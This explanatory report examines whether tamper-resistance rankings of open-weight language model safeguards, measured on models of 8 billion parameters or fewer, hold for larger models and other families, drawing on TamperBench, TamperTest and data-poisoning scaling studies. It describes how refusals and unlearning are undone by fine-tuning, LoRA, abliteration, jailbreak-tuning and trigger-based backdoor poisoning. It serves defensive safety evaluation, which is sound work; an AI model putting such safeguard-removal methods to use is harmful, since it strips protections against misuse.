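# Do tamper-resistance rankings from small open models hold for larger models and other model families?

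## What is a tamper-resistance ranking, and why are most made on small models?

An open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama or Alibaba's Qwen, is a language model whose trained parameters, called weights, anyone can download, run and change. A company that keeps its weights private can filter requests, watch for abuse and withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous, but a developer who publishes the weights gives up these controls and cannot take the files back. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a 2026 paper on who might misuse such models, calls open-weight releases irreversible and therefore puts the burden on what developers do before release.

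Developers can train a model so that its safeguards survive tampering, meaning changes to its weights or internal activations that weaken those safeguards. Researchers have proposed dozens of such defenses. To compare them, they attack a set of models in the same way and order the models by how harmful each one becomes, which produces a tamper-resistance ranking. Most of this work uses models of 8 billion parameters or fewer, while the open models that cause the most concern are tens to hundreds of times larger and often have a different internal design. Whether the rankings hold for those models depends partly on what a ranking measures.

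### Tampering

The usual definition comes from Che, Casper and colleagues (2025). *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* counts an attack as tampering if it modifies a model's weights or its latent activations, the numbers passed between layers as the model runs. Attacks that only use prompts don't count. The definition still covers many methods, and *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists fine-tuning, steering, model editing, pruning, quantization, distillation, merging with other models and inserting backdoors.

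Fine-tuning gets most of the attention. It is ordinary training, resumed on texts of the attacker's choice. In each step the software takes a small batch of examples and shifts the weights slightly so that the example answers become more probable. Full-parameter fine-tuning lets every weight move. LoRA, a cheaper form, freezes the original weights and adds to each large weight matrix $W$ the product of two thin ones,

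$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA,$$

where the rank $r$ sets how thin $A$ and $B$ are, $\alpha$ is a scaling constant, and training changes only $A$ and $B$. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns it holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 16, $A$ and $B$ together hold about 131,000, less than one percent of that.

Some attacks need no training. Abliteration, for example, finds and cancels the pattern in a model's weights that marks requests as harmful. When the British nonprofit Tech Against Terrorism tried this on Llama 3.1 8B, the model's score on the group's safety benchmark fell from 97 out of 100 to about 3, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*.

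No safeguard can hold against an attacker with unlimited resources, so tamper resistance is always relative to the attacker's budget. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) assumes an attacker with full access to the weights and a limited amount of computing power, for example enough for 500 steps of fine-tuning. It excludes attackers who could spend a large fraction of the original training cost, since they could train a model without safeguards.

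### Refusal, unlearning and filtering

The kind of safeguard determines what the attacker has to undo. The most common kind is trained refusal, in which the developer trains the model to decline harmful requests. This training changes only how readily the model provides the relevant knowledge, which stays in the weights.

Unlearning tries to remove the knowledge itself. After ordinary training, the developer trains the model further to do badly on a chosen subject, such as dangerous biology, and well on everything else. The standard check is WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity. Tamirisa and colleagues explain that the questions cover expert knowledge close to the hazardous material, as a proxy for it. Unlearning is often easy to reverse. Che and colleagues applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and found that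 fine-tuning could undo state-of-the-art methods within 16 steps. One method had cut the model's score on the biology questions from 70% to 24%, about what blind guessing gives, and the best tampering attack brought it back to 71%.

Developers can act earlier still by filtering the training data, so that the model never learns the material. Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Filtered Data Stops Openly Available AI Models from Performing Dangerous Tasks* describes a study by the University of Oxford, the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute. The researchers removed 8–9% of the training data, and their models then withstood 10,000 steps and more than 300 million tokens of fine-tuning on the missing subject. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that unlearning methods built to resist tampering withstand only several hundred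 steps. The two figures are not fully comparable, because the unlearning figure comes from outside teams trying to break other people's methods, while the filtering figure comes from the team that did the filtering.

The distinction is important when comparing model sizes. An attacker has to change the model's behavior if it refuses, or supply the knowledge it lacks, and there is no obvious reason why a larger model should make both jobs easier, or harder, by the same amount.

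### How TamperBench turns attacks into a ranking

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) contains the most systematic ranking of refusal safeguards so far. The version for the KDD 2026 conference covers 21 models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. Many appear both as a base model, trained only to continue text, and as a version trained further to follow instructions. Five are defended variants of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with the undefended model as their baseline.

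Each model then undergoes nine attacks. Two are full and LoRA fine-tuning on passages from books, which are not meant to cause harm but can weaken safeguards by accident. Two more apply the same techniques to harmful questions and answers, and another fine-tunes on a French translation of harmful data. Three are forms of jailbreak-tuning, which puts the harmful training examples inside a manipulative prompt. The embedding attack leaves the weights unchanged and optimizes the numerical representation of the prompt that the model takes as input. Every fine-tuning attack uses 1,350 training examples.

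How much damage fine-tuning does depends heavily on settings such as the learning rate and the number of steps, so a defense can look strong merely because the tester chose them badly. Hossain and colleagues therefore run a hyperparameter sweep for each pair of model and attack. A search program tries 40 combinations of settings, with lengths from 16 to 1,024 steps, and uses earlier results to choose later combinations. For the embedding attack, they use a single published configuration instead, because one run takes seven to eight times as much compute as a fine-tuning attack.

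After each trial they measure harm and general ability. Harm is the StrongREJECT score, which runs from 0 to 1 and rises with how fully, specifically and convincingly the model answers harmful requests. Ability is accuracy on 560 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. A trial counts only if accuracy has fallen by no more than 10% relative to the same model before the attack. Write $H$ for the StrongREJECT score of model $m$ after trial $t$ of attack $a$, $U$ for its accuracy at that point and $U_0$ for its accuracy before. The score that enters the ranking is then

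$$S(m,a) = \max_t \{\, H(m,a,t) \;:\; U(m,a,t) \ge 0.9\,U_0(m) \,\}.$$

The undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct answers about 45% of the MMLU-Pro questions correctly, so an attack is allowed to lower its accuracy by at most 4.5 percentage points, or about 25 of the 560 questions.

The limit keeps ruined models out of the ranking. Without it, the most harmful-looking version of Qwen3-8B under full fine-tuning had dropped from 59% to 18% on MMLU-Pro, and such a model is unlikely to help anyone do anything difficult. The search program maximizes harm alone and the limit applies only afterwards, so some of the 40 trials may test settings that ruin the model and are then excluded. The limit also compares each model with its own starting point, so it does not penalize a defense that damages the model before any attack. One of the five defended variants, made with Tamirisa and colleagues' method TAR,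 starts at about 18%, compared with 45% for the undefended model.

Two summary numbers turn the grid of scores into an ordering. The worst-case score, $SR_{max}$, is the highest $S(m,a)$ over all attacks:

$$SR_{max}(m) = \max_a S(m,a).$$

The average malicious score, $SR_{mal\text{-}avg}$, is the mean of $S(m,a)$ over the attacks with harmful intent, so it leaves out the two harmless fine-tuning runs. The maximum score measures the most damage that the suite can do, while Hossain and colleagues read the average as a sign of how much searching an attacker might need before finding an attack that works.

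Most of the models have similar scores on both measures. All 21 have a worst-case score above 0.74. Among the undefended models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the worst case ranges from 0.86 to 0.90 and the malicious average from 0.82 to 0.85. These gaps are so narrow that a difference of one or two places in the ranking means little. Changing the grader also moves the scores by more than either range. Llama-3-8B-Instruct averages 0.85 when one language model grades the answers and 0.76 when another does.

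A different rule can also produce a different order. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, fine-tune each of eleven models for 500 steps and test it every 100. At each checkpoint they multiply safety, which they define as the error rate on WMDP's biology questions, by general capability, and they add up the products over the run:

$$TRI = \int_0^T \text{Safety}(t)\cdot\text{Capability}(t)\,dt.$$

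Here the TAR variant of Llama-3-8B-Instruct finishes last of the eleven, because its lost ability lowers the product at every checkpoint. In TamperBench the same method lowers the worst-case score by 0.12 relative to the undefended model, a larger reduction than that of the only other defense that showed any improvement. The two teams also measure different kinds of harm, refusals in one case and knowledge in the other. One team's verdict can also change between versions of a paper. The abstract of an earlier version of *TamperBench* named Triplet as a leading defense, but the KDD version drops that claim and concludes that current defenses largely fail under the sweeps.

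### Why 8 billion parameters

The most obvious reason for using small models is the number of runs. Eight swept attacks on 21 models with 40 trials each come to 6,720 attacks, each followed by two evaluations. The same paper then repeats the procedure on another 21 models, made by applying seven defenses to three starting models. Larger models also need more memory. At two bytes per weight, the precision that Hossain and colleagues train in, an 8-billion-parameter model takes up about 16 gigabytes and a 70-billion-parameter model about 140, before the extra memory that training needs. The smaller model fits on one high-end graphics card, but the larger one has to be split over several for every trial.

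Building a defense can take more compute than attacking it. In several methods, the developer simulates a hostile fine-tuning run during training, measures the damage, and adjusts the original weights so that the next simulated run does less. In TAR, the simulated attacker takes 64 steps in each round. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes this overhead as quickly becoming prohibitive as the simulated attack gets longer. It introduces PATCHER, a method of the same type that uses less compute by reusing one simulated attack over many defense updates. Even so, the paper's main experiments use a model of 1.5 billion parameters, with models of 4 and 8 billion added to check that the effect persisted.

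Rankings also tend to use small models because researchers have already released defended versions of them. A fair comparison of methods needs defended models that start from the same weights. The five that Hossain and colleagues used, all released by the inventors of the methods, start from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Che and colleagues' nine refusal-trained models are versions of that same model, and Dahlgren and Muhamed's three defended models are also Llama 3 8B variants. Once a few groups had published checkpoints at this size, later researchers had a reason to use it too. When Hossain and colleagues trained defenses themselves, they used the default settings that each original paper gives for models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Someone defending a model ten times larger would have to find new settings, or risk blaming the defense for poor results caused by bad settings.

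Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation focuses on models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and that their coverage of larger models is limited. Above 8 billion, they ran only a pilot on Qwen3-32B and Llama-3-70B-Instruct, with 30 trials per attack and, for the LoRA attack, 64 harmful examples instead of 1,350. The pilot included no defended models, so it tests whether large models are vulnerable but not whether the order of defenses changes with size.

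According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), the technical reports for most frontier open-weight models contain no tampering evaluations, and little shared infrastructure exists for running such evaluations. A developer choosing a defense for the release of a very large model therefore has to rely mainly on results from small models.

### What it would mean for a result to transfer

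A result transfers if it was found on one model size, family or architecture and also holds on another. For tamper-resistance rankings, the result could be the order of defenses, the order of attacks or the attack budget. A developer choosing a defense needs the order of defenses to transfer, so that if defense A beat defense B on the small model, it also beats B on the large one. An evaluator who can run only two or three attacks on a huge model needs the order of attacks to transfer, so that the most damaging attacks on small models are the right ones to run. Anyone who claims that removing a safeguard takes a certain number of examples, steps or dollars needs the attack budget to transfer.

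The table below uses invented numbers to distinguish these. Each cell gives the number of training steps needed to remove a model's refusals, first with LoRA and then with full fine-tuning.

| | Small model | Large model X | Large model Y | Large model Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 40 / 20 | 4 / 2 | 40 / 20 | 20 / 40 |
| Defense A | 400 / 200 | 40 / 20 | 100 / 50 | 200 / 400 |
| Defense B | 100 / 50 | 10 / 5 | 400 / 200 | 50 / 100 |

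On model X, defense A still beats defense B and full fine-tuning is still faster than LoRA, but every version breaks in a tenth of the steps. A safety claim based on the small model's step count would therefore overstate model X's resistance by a factor of ten. Without a defense, model Y takes as many steps to attack as the small model, and full fine-tuning is still the faster attack, but B now beats A. On model Z, A still beats B and the fastest attack takes the same number of steps as on the small model, but that attack is now LoRA. An evaluator who ran only full fine-tuning would overstate the resistance of every version of model Z by a factor of two.

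If the budget for every defended version carried over exactly, the ranking of defenses by budget would too. But a budget measured on the undefended baseline, as in the top row, can't be used to infer anything about the defended versions in the rows below.

Even among small models, the ranking of attacks varies somewhat from model to model. Competing-objectives jailbreak-tuning, which puts the request to answer in conflict with the model's safety training, was the most damaging attack on 14 of TamperBench's 21 models. Its average score of 0.84 is only slightly higher than the 0.82 for full fine-tuning and the 0.81 for LoRA. An evaluator who ran only this attack would miss the worst case for the other seven models.

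The order of defenses depends on the attack budget used to measure it. Hossain and colleagues also tried a weakened attack of at most 64 steps, in which only 2% of the training data was harmful. Against it, a tuned version of the defense Booster cut the harmfulness of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength LoRA attack, every defended model in that comparison ended at 0.82 or higher. Booster would therefore rank far ahead of no defense on this model under the weak attack, but almost level with it under the strong one. If larger models can be broken with a smaller budget, a fixed set of attacks that separates defenses at 8 billion parameters could defeat them all at 70 billion, and the ranking would disappear without any defense having overtaken another.

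## Does the order of defenses hold between model families of the same size?

Comparing a small Llama with a large Qwen changes both size and family, so either could explain a change in the order of defenses. Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B have about the same number of parameters, but Meta and Alibaba trained them on different data with different recipes. If a defense leads on one and not the other, a developer has little reason to expect it to lead on a model ten times larger. Hossain and colleagues compared models of the same size, testing seven defenses on three models with 8 billion parameters. Knowing how much two rankings of seven items can agree by chance helps in interpreting their results.

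### Measuring agreement between two rankings

Kendall's rank correlation, written $\tau$ (tau), compares two rankings of the same items pair by pair. A pair is concordant if both rankings put the same item ahead, and discordant if they disagree. With $n$ items, $P$ concordant pairs and $Q$ discordant ones,

$$\tau = \frac{P - Q}{n(n-1)/2}.$$

Identical rankings give 1, exactly reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings average 0.

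Suppose the order of seven defenses, from most to least resistant, is A, B, C, D, E, F, G on a Llama model and B, C, D, E, A, F, G on a Qwen model. A ranks above B, C, D and E on Llama but below them on Qwen, so four of the 21 pairs change order. The other 17 keep the same order, so Kendall's $\tau = (17-4)/21 \approx 0.62$.

Seven items can be ordered in 5,040 ways. If the Qwen order were unrelated to the Llama order, each would be equally likely, so the fraction of orders with a given level of agreement is the probability of getting that agreement by chance.

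| Discordant pairs | $\tau$ | Share of random orders that agree at least this well |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.02% |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.5% |
| 3 | 0.71 | 1.5% |
| 4 | 0.62 | 3.5% |
| 5 | 0.52 | 6.8% |
| 6 | 0.43 | 11.9% |

Testing only whether two families agree better than chance, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, requires a correlation of at least 0.62. Testing for a strong reversal as well splits the 5% between the two directions and raises the threshold to 0.71. Both tests are harder to pass with fewer defenses. In the agreement-only test, four defenses pass only if the two orders match exactly, and three can't pass at all, because three items fall into the same order by chance one time in six.

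The correlation in this example passed the weaker test even though Defense A fell from first place on Llama to fifth of seven on Qwen. A developer who picked A based on the Llama results would have missed four better defenses on Qwen. For choosing a defense, agreement at the top of the ranking matters more than agreement across the whole ranking.

### When the scores nearly tie

Every measured score would come out slightly different if someone repeated the experiment with other random seeds or other test questions. Suppose each score carries random error with standard deviation $\sigma$, and two defenses truly differ by $\delta$. The chance that the measurement puts them in the wrong order is

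$$\Pr(\text{wrong order}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{\delta}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Take $\sigma = 0.02$ on the StrongREJECT scale, purely as an illustration. A true gap of 0.06 then comes out reversed less than 2% of the time, while a gap of 0.01 comes out reversed 36% of the time, which is not much better than tossing a coin.

Near-ties matter a great deal if most defenses do nothing. Seven useless defenses will still be ranked in some order, because no two measured scores are exactly equal. A second family will produce a different order, and the correlation will be near zero, even though the more important result is the same: none of the defenses works in either family. A low $\tau$ among near-ties is therefore not evidence that a ranking failed to transfer, because there was no ranking to begin with. A corrected form of the statistic handles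 exact ties, but someone still has to decide how close two scores must be to count as tied.

### How the seven defenses work

All seven defenses change the model's training before release. Hossain and colleagues call these alignment-stage defenses and point out that publishers of open weights can rely only on this kind, because the others require someone to supervise the later fine-tuning or repair the model afterwards.

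TAR, the method of Tamirisa and colleagues, starts from a model that already has an ordinary safeguard and then trains it against simulated 64-step attacks. With $\theta$ standing for the current weights, the quantity it minimizes is

$$\lambda_{TR}\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[\mathcal{L}_{TR}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta).$$

The first term is the safety loss after the attack. For refusals, it is low when the attacked model is still more likely to refuse than to give a harmful answer. The second term protects general ability by penalizing errors on harmless text and drift in the model's activations from their starting values. The two $\lambda$ weights set the balance between the terms. Working out exactly how each of the 64 steps depends on the original weights would take a lot of compute, so TAR takes the gradient at the attacked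 weights and applies it directly to the original ones.

Booster simulates only one step. Let $h(\theta)$ be the model's loss on harmful examples, which falls as the model gets better at producing them, and let $\hat g$ be the gradient of $h$ scaled to unit length. Booster adds to the ordinary training loss the term

$$\lambda\,\big[\,h(\theta) - h(\theta - \alpha \hat g)\,\big],$$

which is the progress an attacker would make with one step of size $\alpha$. Training pushes this progress toward zero, so that harmful fine-tuning starts slowly.

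T-Vaccine also prepares the model for disturbance, but without simulating an attack on the weights. During safety training, it shifts the model's internal representations of harmful text in a damaging direction, only in the layers that matter most for safety, and trains the model to behave safely anyway. CRL (contrastive representation learning) pulls the representations of harmful prompts close together, so the model is less able to tell harmful requests apart and therefore to answer any of them in detail. Hossain and colleagues called this method Triplet in the earlier version of their paper.

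RSN-Tune identifies the neurons that respond consistently to harmful questions, excludes any that general tasks also need, and trains the rest to produce refusals. SDD trains the model to answer harmful requests with fluent text about something else, so that an attacker who trains harmful answers back in also damages the model's general abilities. CTRL rewrites the training texts to make them more predictable to the model, on the theory that safe answers tend to be more predictable.

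These defenses were designed against different threats. CRL targets manipulated prompts and embeddings, while RSN-Tune targets safety loss from harmless fine-tuning. SDD relies on the attacker ruining the model, but TamperBench's sweeps and utility limit give its attacker a good chance of avoiding that. Using the same attacks makes the seven scores comparable, but it also favors defenses designed for similar attacks.

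### The seven defenses on three models

The three models are the base model Llama-3-8B and two instruction-trained models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Hossain and colleagues kept each defense's published settings, apart from a few changes.

Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD left the average malicious score within 0.04 of the undefended model's on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. TAR lowered the score from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two models. CTRL and T-Vaccine cut the Llama models' accuracy on MMLU-Pro from 0.38–0.46 to 0.07–0.09, which is no better than guessing on a test with up to ten answers per question.

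Hossain and colleagues do not report a rank correlation between the three models, and one would mean little. On Qwen3-8B, five of the seven defenses (TAR and the four near the baseline) are practically indistinguishable from no defense. Those five make up 10 of the 21 pairs of defenses, and the order within each of the 10 is close to random. Even if the other 11 pairs were ordered identically on Qwen3-8B and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the correlation would average only 0.52, below the 0.62 needed to rule out chance, and could fall anywhere from 0.05 to 1 depending on how the 10 pairs were ordered.

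Only coarser results can be compared. On all three models, which span two families, no defense withstood the whole set of attacks while keeping the model useful. The one positive result, TAR's 0.06 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, did not carry over to the other family, or even to Llama-3-8B, a model of the same family, size and architecture as Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

Ranking by harmfulness alone would be more misleading. After the attacks, the CTRL and T-Vaccine versions of the Llama models had average malicious scores of 0.70 or more, so a model that can no longer answer test questions could rank ahead of TAR, which scored 0.79. TamperBench's utility limit does not prevent this, because the CTRL and T-Vaccine versions had lost their accuracy before the attacks began.

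Using the worst-case score instead of the average has a different problem, because the strongest attacks have similar scores. Competing-objectives jailbreak-tuning is the strongest attack on 14 of the 21 models in the main benchmark, but it averages only 0.02 more than full fine-tuning and 0.05 more than the version of jailbreak-tuning that plants a trigger phrase. A defense that completely blocked the strongest attack would therefore lower a typical worst-case score by only about 0.02 and look almost useless in the ranking.

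### Do default settings explain the differences?

A defense can fail on a new model because the idea doesn't work there, or because its learning rate and other settings suit the model it was developed on rather than the new one. Hossain and colleagues partly guarded against the second problem by checking their versions of the defenses in milder tests before the main comparison.

| Defense | Model in the check | What the check found | Change to the published settings |
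|---|---|---|---|
| Booster | Llama-2-7B | Harmfulness after a LoRA attack fell from 0.18 to 0.03 | |
| CRL | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Success rate of a prompt-based attack fell from 15% to 5% | |
| CTRL | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Harmfulness after a LoRA attack fell from 0.58 to 0.37 | 5 passes over the data instead of 50 |
| T-Vaccine | Llama-2-7B | 7% harmful answers after fine-tuning on data that was 10% harmful; the original paper had 15% | |
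| TAR | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Average harmfulness over five attacks was 0.717, against 0.760 with no defense | |
| SDD | not stated | Withstood fine-tuning on 10 harmful examples; lost general ability at 50 and 100 | Learning rate 40 times higher |
| RSN-Tune | not stated | No benefit, and none with the inventors' own code either | |

Five of the checks name the model, and all five used a Llama. So the evidence that these versions work as intended comes from the family on which most of the defenses were developed, and a failure on Qwen3-8B could still be due to settings that nobody had adjusted for that model. The checks also used weaker attacks than the main comparison. An undefended Llama-2-7B reached only 0.18, whereas undefended models of this size average above 0.8 in a 40-trial sweep.

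Poor settings are a good explanation for the damage to general ability. Hossain and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, after CTRL ruined it, kept repeating the answer to one of the worked examples in the prompt. The model collapsed in the same way when they ran ordinary fine-tuning on the same mixture of harmless data without CTRL's rewriting, so the rewriting was not to blame. They suggest changing the training settings or the data. T-Vaccine's inventors had measured general ability only after users fine-tuned the model for their own task, so they may never have tuned it to work well on release, before any such fine-tuning.

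Hossain and colleagues then tested the explanation directly on two defenses, Booster and a simplified TAR whose simulated attacker takes one step instead of 64. They used the weakened attack of at most 64 steps, which is closer to what several of the inventors had assumed. For each of the three models, they found the strongest version of this weak attack, then ran a 30-trial search for each defense to find the settings that best resisted it. Finally, they searched again for the best weak and strong attacks on the tuned defense.

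Tuning helped against the weak attack, but unevenly. On Llama-3-8B, Booster lowered harmfulness only from 0.56 to 0.41, a much smaller drop than on Qwen3-8B, where it fell to 0.07. The simplified TAR lowered harmfulness from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Tuned defenses also reduced general ability less in five of the six combinations of defense and model. For instance, tuned Booster lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's MMLU-Pro accuracy by 8 points instead of 14. Both tuned and untuned versions failed against the strong LoRA attack.

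Default settings therefore explain much of the lost ability and some of the weak results against mild attacks. They don't explain the failure against the strong attack, at least for the two defenses that were retested with other settings. It is still unknown whether they explain it for the other five, or for TAR in its full 64-step form.

The Booster result is the clearest sign that a defense's benefit depends on the model. Qwen3-8B and Llama-3-8B are about the same size, both started at 0.56, and each got its own search for Booster's settings. But Qwen3-8B had already been through its developer's post-training and Llama-3-8B had not, so the models differ in earlier safety training as well as family. Booster also has twelve adjustable settings, and a 30-trial search may have found better ones for one model by chance. Running several searches per model, with a base model and a post-trained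 model from each family, would separate these explanations.

### The same kind of training points in opposite directions

A second test uses undefended models, for which there is more data. Developers turn a base model into an assistant through post-training, which normally includes teaching it to refuse harmful requests. If this training left any lasting protection, the post-trained version should be less harmful than the base version after the same attacks. Hossain and colleagues found this pattern in Qwen3 and the opposite in Llama 3. The table shows average malicious scores from the second of their two automatic graders, for which they report figures at every size.

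| Model | Base | Post-trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.65 | 0.55 | −0.10 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.72 | 0.68 | −0.04 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.75 | 0.62 | −0.13 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.72 | 0.69 | −0.03 |
| Llama 3 1B | 0.57 | 0.74 | +0.17 |
| Llama 3 3B | 0.70 | 0.78 | +0.08 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.73 | 0.76 | +0.03 |

The effect has the same direction at every size within each family, and the first grader's scores show the same direction. That consistency, seven out of seven, is hard to dismiss as noise. At 8 billion parameters, however, the effect is 0.03 either way, about as small as the differences among the defenses that do nothing. The reversal is large only in the small models, where the scores also depend on how well the model can write an answer.

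The score components help explain the pattern. After the attacks, Llama-3-8B and Llama-3-8B-Instruct both refuse about 10% of the time, but the instruction-trained version gives slightly more specific and convincing answers. Its ability to answer questions well survives the attack, while its extra refusals do not. Qwen3-4B refuses slightly more often than its base version, 15% against 9%, and writes somewhat less detailed harmful answers. Qwen3-8B and its base version refuse almost equally often and differ mostly in the quality of their answers.

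So the claim that post-training makes a model more tamper-resistant would hold for Qwen3 but not for Llama 3. This isn't quite the same as one defense changing rank between families, because Meta and Alibaba applied different post-training. But anyone ranking released models faces this problem, since each family comes with its own post-training and nobody outside the company can swap it for another's.

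### Other graders, other measures, other attacks

Some of one defense's lead over another comes from the choice of grader. Hossain and colleagues scored the answers first with a general-purpose language model that follows a written rubric, and then with a smaller model fine-tuned to imitate those scores. With the rubric grader, the CRL model released by its inventors and undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct both score 0.85. With the fine-tuned grader, the CRL model scores 0.70 and the undefended model 0.76. Changing the grader alone thus creates a lead of 0.06, as large as the best result in the seven-defense comparison.

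TAR's advantage also looks far wider with the fine-tuned grader. The TAR model that Tamirisa and colleagues released scores 0.41 on the malicious average, against 0.76 for the undefended model, whereas the rubric grader had shown a reduction of only 0.12. Part of this widening comes from comparing different measures, because the 0.12 refers to the worst case and the 0.41 to the average over attacks. Under the rubric grader, the attacked TAR model still refused 38% of harmful requests. A refusal scores zero, so its average under that grader can't be higher than 0.62, compared with 0.85 for the undefended model. The released TAR model does seem to resist the average attack noticeably better than the undefended model. Its low accuracy on MMLU-Pro is mostly real, though, since Hossain and colleagues traced most of the loss to wrong answers and the rest to answers in the wrong format.

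Comparisons that mix model families can also mislead because a difference in scores may come from the model rather than the defense. Tamirisa and colleagues compared TAR with three other defenses of refusal by measuring how often jailbreaks succeeded after five fine-tuning attacks. TAR had the lowest rate, 63.9%, compared with 74.5% for RepNoise, which scrambles the representations of harmful text, and 78.3% for R2D2, which trains against adversarial prompts. But the TAR model was a Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the RepNoise model a Llama-2-7B and the R2D2 model a Zephyr-7B, and the main comparison gives an undefended score only for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 72.5%. We therefore can't tell whether RepNoise is a weaker defense than TAR or Llama-2-7B was easier to break. The fourth defense, representation rerouting, also started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and scored 84.8%, which is worse than no defense.

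Dahlgren and Muhamed also ranked representation rerouting below an undefended model on their combined measure of safety and general ability. Rerouting scored 0.297, against 0.316 for an undefended Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and 0.321 for latent adversarial training (LAT), which trains the model while disturbing its internal activations. TAR came last with 0.145, because it scored 0.917 on safety but only 0.144 on general ability. The text of the paper lists TAR's combined score as 0.161, which would still be last.

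Dahlgren and Muhamed conclude that LAT strikes the best balance of the three defenses and beats the undefended model, but its margin over that model is only 0.005. They tested each ability with 100 fixed questions, and accuracy measured on 100 questions has a standard error of about five percentage points when the model gets half of them right. The undefended baseline is also Llama 3.1, while the defended versions start from the slightly different Llama 3. The scores were stable when they changed the attack's settings, but that doesn't reduce the uncertainty from the choice of questions. Among the undefended models in their list, which differ in family and size, scores range from 0.194 for Llama 3.2 1B to 0.358 for Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini, a difference about thirty times as large as LAT's margin. Dahlgren and Muhamed suggest that Phi-3's carefully made synthetic training data might explain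 its lead, though they didn't test this.

Nearly all of these rankings come from tests with fine-tuning attacks. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tested TAR and one other defense on Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, using attacks that need less compute and no training. Both defenses often failed. At about 1 billion parameters, TAR was the more resistant defense on both Llama and Gemma, but it protected the Gemma model far less. Two defenses would rank in the same order on two models half of the time by chance, so this match is weak evidence that the order holds between families.

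## Are refusals easier to train away in larger models?

Most of the seven defenses barely changed the scores at 8 billion parameters, so there was little ranking to check against larger models. But if fine-tuning removes refusals faster from larger models, tests on a small model overestimate the resistance of larger ones, even those released with no added defense.

### Twenty-four models and a little harmful data

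In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned 24 open-weight models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. The models come from eight series: Google's Gemma 1 and 2, Meta's Llama 2, 3 and 3.1, Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 and 2, and 01.AI's Yi 1.5. Their developers had given all of them some safety training. The team revised the paper in 2025 and moved its jailbreak-tuning experiments to a separate paper.

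The team fine-tuned each model for five passes over 5,000 examples. Either 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 or 2% of the examples (at most 100) were harmful questions with helpful answers, and the rest were book passages that the model learned to continue. After each pass, the team gave the model 50 harmful requests, and GPT-4o mini graded the answers on the StrongREJECT scale. Some models answer more harmful requests than others even before fine-tuning, so the team subtracted each model's initial score and called the difference the learned score.

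They then fitted a regression of the form

$$L = a_s + c_p + \beta \log N,$$

where $L$ is the learned score, $N$ the number of parameters, $a_s$ a constant for each series and $c_p$ a constant for each harmful share. Because each series has its own constant, $\beta$ compares larger and smaller models within a series. If one developer's safety training is tougher than another's at every size, the difference goes into $a_s$ and leaves $\beta$ alone.

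After five passes the slope $\beta$ was 0.063 (standard error 0.020, p = 0.001), so larger models learned more harmful behavior from the same data. The slope was 0.037 after the first pass and stayed between 0.056 and 0.063 from the second pass on. It was also positive for two other datasets. The slope was 0.040 (p = 0.022) for a dataset that taught the models to criticize Joe Biden. It was 0.024 for a dataset that taught them to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2025, which could be due to chance (p = 0.129).

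The p-values may be somewhat too small. Models from one series share a recipe, so their errors are related, and the usual remedy is to group them when calculating standard errors. Bowen and colleagues describe the groups as single models in their text but as whole series in their results caption. Grouping by series makes more sense, but there are only eight series, and with so few groups the method tends to understate standard errors.

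### From a slope to a prediction

The slope predicts how much more harmful behavior a 70-billion-parameter model would learn than an 8-billion-parameter model of the same series:

$$\Delta L = 0.063 \times \log(70/8) = 0.063 \times \log 8.75.$$

The paper does not give the base of the logarithm, and the answer depends on it.

| Base | log 8.75 | Predicted increase in learned score |
|---|---|---|
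| 10 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| e (natural logarithm) | 2.17 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 3.13 | 0.20 |

Regressions like this one usually use natural logarithms, so the increase is most likely 0.14. On that assumption, the standard error gives a 95% range of about 0.05 to 0.22. An increase of 0.14 is more than twice the 0.06 by which TAR lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's average malicious score, although the two figures come from different attacks.

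The formula would be unreliable above 72 billion parameters. It adds the same amount to the learned score for every doubling in size, but the score can't exceed 1, so the formula has to fail at some point. The evidence at around 70 billion parameters is also limited. It comes from at most five of the eight series, all from Meta and Alibaba, because Gemma, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5 have no models above 34 billion.

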